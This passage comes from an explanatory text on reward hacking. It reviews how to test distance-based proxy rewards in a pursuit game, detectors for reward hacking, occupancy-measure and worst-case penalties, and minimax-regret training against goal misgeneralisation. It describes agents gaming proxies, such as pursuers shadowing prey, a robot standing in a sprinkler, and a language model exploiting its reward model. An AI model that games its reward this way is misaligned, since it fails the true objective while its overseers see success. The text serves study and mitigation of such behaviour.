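(0.08 − 0.20 × 0.08) / (0.40 × 0.183) ≈ 0.87,

where 0.40 and 0.183 are the standard deviations of the two quantities. A designer who checked this figure would have good reason to trust the proxy. But a pursuer trained on closeness alone would learn to shadow the prey, since every tackle costs it closeness. It would earn almost five times the proxy reward and catch nothing.

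### How to test a distance term

To test a distance term, a designer needs to count the true objective, such as catches, separately from the reward. Logging each reward term on its own also helps. Suppose a catch adds 12 to the reward and each unit of distance subtracts 0.35 per step, as in the underwater chase described earlier. A 100-step episode with an average distance of 2 and a catch at the end earns 12 − 70 = −58. One with an average distance of 1 and no catch earns −35, which is 23 higher.

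The next step is to plot the proxy and the catches throughout training, because a plot that stops too early could miss a sudden collapse in catches. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward both rose at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Such a plot can also be misleading when several agents are learning. If the prey learns to dodge at the last moment, the pursuers may get closer to it but catch it less often, even though they have improved. To check for this, the designer can save the pursuers at several stages of training and test each version against the same frozen prey. If later versions also catch this prey less often, the decline is due to changes in the pursuers.

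Another test is to train new teams several times at each of four weights for the distance term: zero, half the normal weight, normal and double. This is also an easy way to preview behavior on other maps, because doubling the weight changes the balance of rewards much as doubling the arena's width does.

The designer should also create situations in which the proxy and the objective favor different actions. The prey might stand behind a long wall, or a pursuer might have to move away from the prey to block an exit. Some of these situations may be impossible to solve, so the designer could train a separate team on them alone to see what is achievable.

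The remaining tests change the co-players, the arena and the size of the team, preferably one at a time. Co-players should include agents from separate training runs and an opponent trained specifically to beat the frozen policy. For a new arena or team size, the designer should test the frozen agents and also train new ones with the same reward. The table shows how to read the main results:

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
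|---|---|---|
| Plot over training | Closeness rises, catches against fixed prey fall | Reward gaming |
| New training without the term | Just as many catches | The term is unnecessary |
| New training with half or double the weight | Catches change sharply | The weight will need retuning on other maps |
| Prey behind a wall | High proxy reward, few catches | The reward is flawed |
| Prey behind a wall | Low proxy reward, purposeful movement | The policy has learned another goal |
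| Unfamiliar teammates | Catches fall | The team relies on its training partners' habits |
| New arena or team size | Frozen agents fail, new agents succeed | The reward design transfers, the policy does not |
| New arena or team size | Both fail | The reward design does not transfer, or the task is harder |

A scripted pursuer that plays well can help explain the last result. If it still catches the prey, the task is possible and the reward is the most likely explanation.

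### Automatic detection

Designers can automate part of this monitoring. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and tasks designed to provoke gaming. One detector compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its value in normal episodes. Another tracks the correlation between the two rewards over 50 steps and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below its expected level.

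Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detectors found 81.7% of the cases, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained hacking. In 1,000 similar episodes, they would find about 174 of 213 cases and raise about 48 false alarms. The best general-purpose anomaly detector in the comparison found 67.1% of cases, and 72.4% of its alarms were correct.

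Hacking usually appeared in the middle of training. It developed gradually in 67% of cases, began suddenly in 24% and came and went in 9%, so occasional checks could easily miss it.

Shihab and colleagues also tested ways to reduce reward hacking, including rebalanced rewards and adversarial training. Together, these methods made hacking 54.6% less frequent but lowered performance by 9.1%. The paper reports 54.6% as the largest reduction, but its figures for three simulated applications work out to reductions of at least 64%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

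The detectors that compare proxy with true reward need a clear measure of the true objective during training. Catches are easy to count, but comfort and helpfulness are hard to measure. Shihab and colleagues trained their agents with single-agent algorithms, so the detection rates may not hold when several agents learn together. For example, prey that learns to dodge could trigger the detector that tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward, even if the pursuers aren't gaming the proxy.

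### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

If a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, a designer can penalise agents for leaving them. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting less. The first three rows of the chase table are a simple version. Training maximises

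J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with χ² = Σ μ(x)²/μ₀(x) − 1.

Here μ(x) is the new policy's share for combination x, and μ₀(x) is the base policy's. The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The penalty therefore weakens as this correlation gets stronger.

In the chase, λ is about 0.195. Shadowing has a √χ² of 4.64, mainly because it spends 95% of its steps on behaviour that takes up only 4% of ordinary play. The penalty lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.04. Faster pursuit has a √χ² of 0.5 and scores 0.30, while ordinary play scores 0.20. The penalised score ranks the three policies by how much they catch.

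The penalty comes from a lower bound on the change in true reward:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

For faster pursuit, the right-hand side is about 0.29, which guarantees at least 13.4 catches per 100 steps, and the actual figure is 16. For shadowing, the bound is below zero catches, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. If ordinary play contained no shadowing, χ² would be infinite.

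Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on the probabilities of actions rather than how often situations arise. This penalty can miss gaming that builds up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the diabetes simulation, it put the cost of insulin first. A robot that watered tomatoes earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appeared watered. The language model learned from a small reward model, while a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

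| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

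(For the language model, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. The last two penalty figures differ only in the formula for measuring the difference.)

In every setting, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while training with the occupancy penalty did better. In traffic and diabetes treatment, the penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic setting it closed only 11%, so a policy can avoid gaming the proxy and still fall far short of the true objective. In traffic, a version of the penalty that compared only states, not actions, hardly improved on the base policy.

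Each of these experiments had one learner, even the traffic experiment, where one policy controlled the autonomous cars. The bound compares two distributions of situations and actions, so it would also hold for a group if the distributions covered every agent's actions. But no agent controls the whole distribution. If the prey changes its habits, the pursuers meet new situations and incur a larger penalty even though their own policy hasn't changed. Catches may also fall below the base level because the prey has improved, which would count as reward hacking under the definition even if the pursuers were playing as well as possible.

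### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They show that the problem reduces to maximising

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

where m is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the base policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' objective, but subtracting m² makes the penalty smaller for a given shift in behaviour.

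For faster pursuit in the chase, m is 0.5 and m² equals χ², so the penalty disappears. The guaranteed number of catches rises from 13.4 to 16 per 100 steps, which is the true number. The bound is exact because the pursuer, when in range, keeps the same ratio of tackling to not tackling as in ordinary play. The only difference is that it spends more time near the prey, which the proxy measures in full. If the pursuer also tackled less often when in range, some of the penalty would remain.

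Liu and colleagues used the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues. Their policies earned more than the earlier method's under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. The advantage under the worst-case reward is partly expected, because only the new method trains for that measure. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlation levels. Across these samples, their policies generally scored higher on average, and their scores varied less.

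Some of the improvement came from better estimates of occupancy. Both methods train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. In the earlier method, this network received too little training and sometimes failed to detect behaviour that the base policy never showed. More training improved the earlier method too.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance, collisions and catches in a chase. The weights of the worst-case reward then show the designer which features the policy neglects. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

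Both methods need a value for r, which is hard to know if the true reward is hidden. According to Liu and colleagues, the earlier method's setting was chosen using the true reward, which designers often cannot see. Liu and colleagues instead chose the value of r that gave the best worst-case return. This value ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in diabetes treatment.

This method also trains one learner in a fixed environment, and it prepares the policy for a different reward but not for a different opponent. When co-players learn, the designer would have to measure the correlation again, because closeness may predict catches with one prey but not another.

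### Training where the goals disagree

A correct reward does not prevent goal misgeneralisation if training rarely includes situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to focus training on these situations. They measure regret, the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return the policy gets.

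In the paper's main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return. If training stops within 0.02 of that best average, it may well stop at this policy.

The first of their two theorems generalizes this. If the share of revealing mazes is at most the margin by which training may fall short, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal and can do badly once revealing mazes become common. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

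The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where an adversary chooses the mix of mazes with the highest regret and training minimizes that regret. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary chooses mazes where this lowers the mouse's return. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the same mazes. This assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze, and a slightly weaker guarantee holds if it does not.

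In practice, a program approximates the adversary by keeping a collection of high-regret mazes and reusing them during training. A more flexible version called ACCEL also makes small random changes to the mazes. The program estimates the best possible return in each maze from the highest return the mouse has achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the true maximum return.

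The experiments covered three tasks: the corner task, one in which the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one in which the mouse collected keys to open chests. The key task had more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key made sense, but it had more keys than chests in the test. For the mouse to learn the right goal through ordinary training on random mazes, about 10% of the mazes had to be revealing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

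In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the training mazes were revealing. ACCEL succeeded at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when it calculated regret from the true maximum return. But with estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance, so the estimate of the maximum was too low and ACCEL chose the wrong mazes. When training contained no revealing mazes, the methods could succeed only if the random changes could create some.

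Minimax regret is a remedy for goal misgeneralisation but not for a flawed proxy, because it relies on a reward that remains correct in the situations that reveal the misgeneralisation. If the reward is closeness, the method will train pursuers to stay close to the prey on every map, including maps where this prevents a catch.

The experiments had one mouse and no co-players. The theorems could cover co-players with frozen policies if each situation specified their behaviour as well as the map. The adversary could then choose partners like the anti-expert, which led an agent to the wrong spheres, until blindly following partners no longer benefited the agent.

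Co-players that keep learning are harder to include because the best possible return changes with their skill. Suppose a pursuer once caught a clumsy prey ten times on a map, but the prey has since improved so much that even perfect play yields only two catches. A pursuer that makes both catches has zero regret, but the program would still estimate its regret as eight and keep returning to that map.
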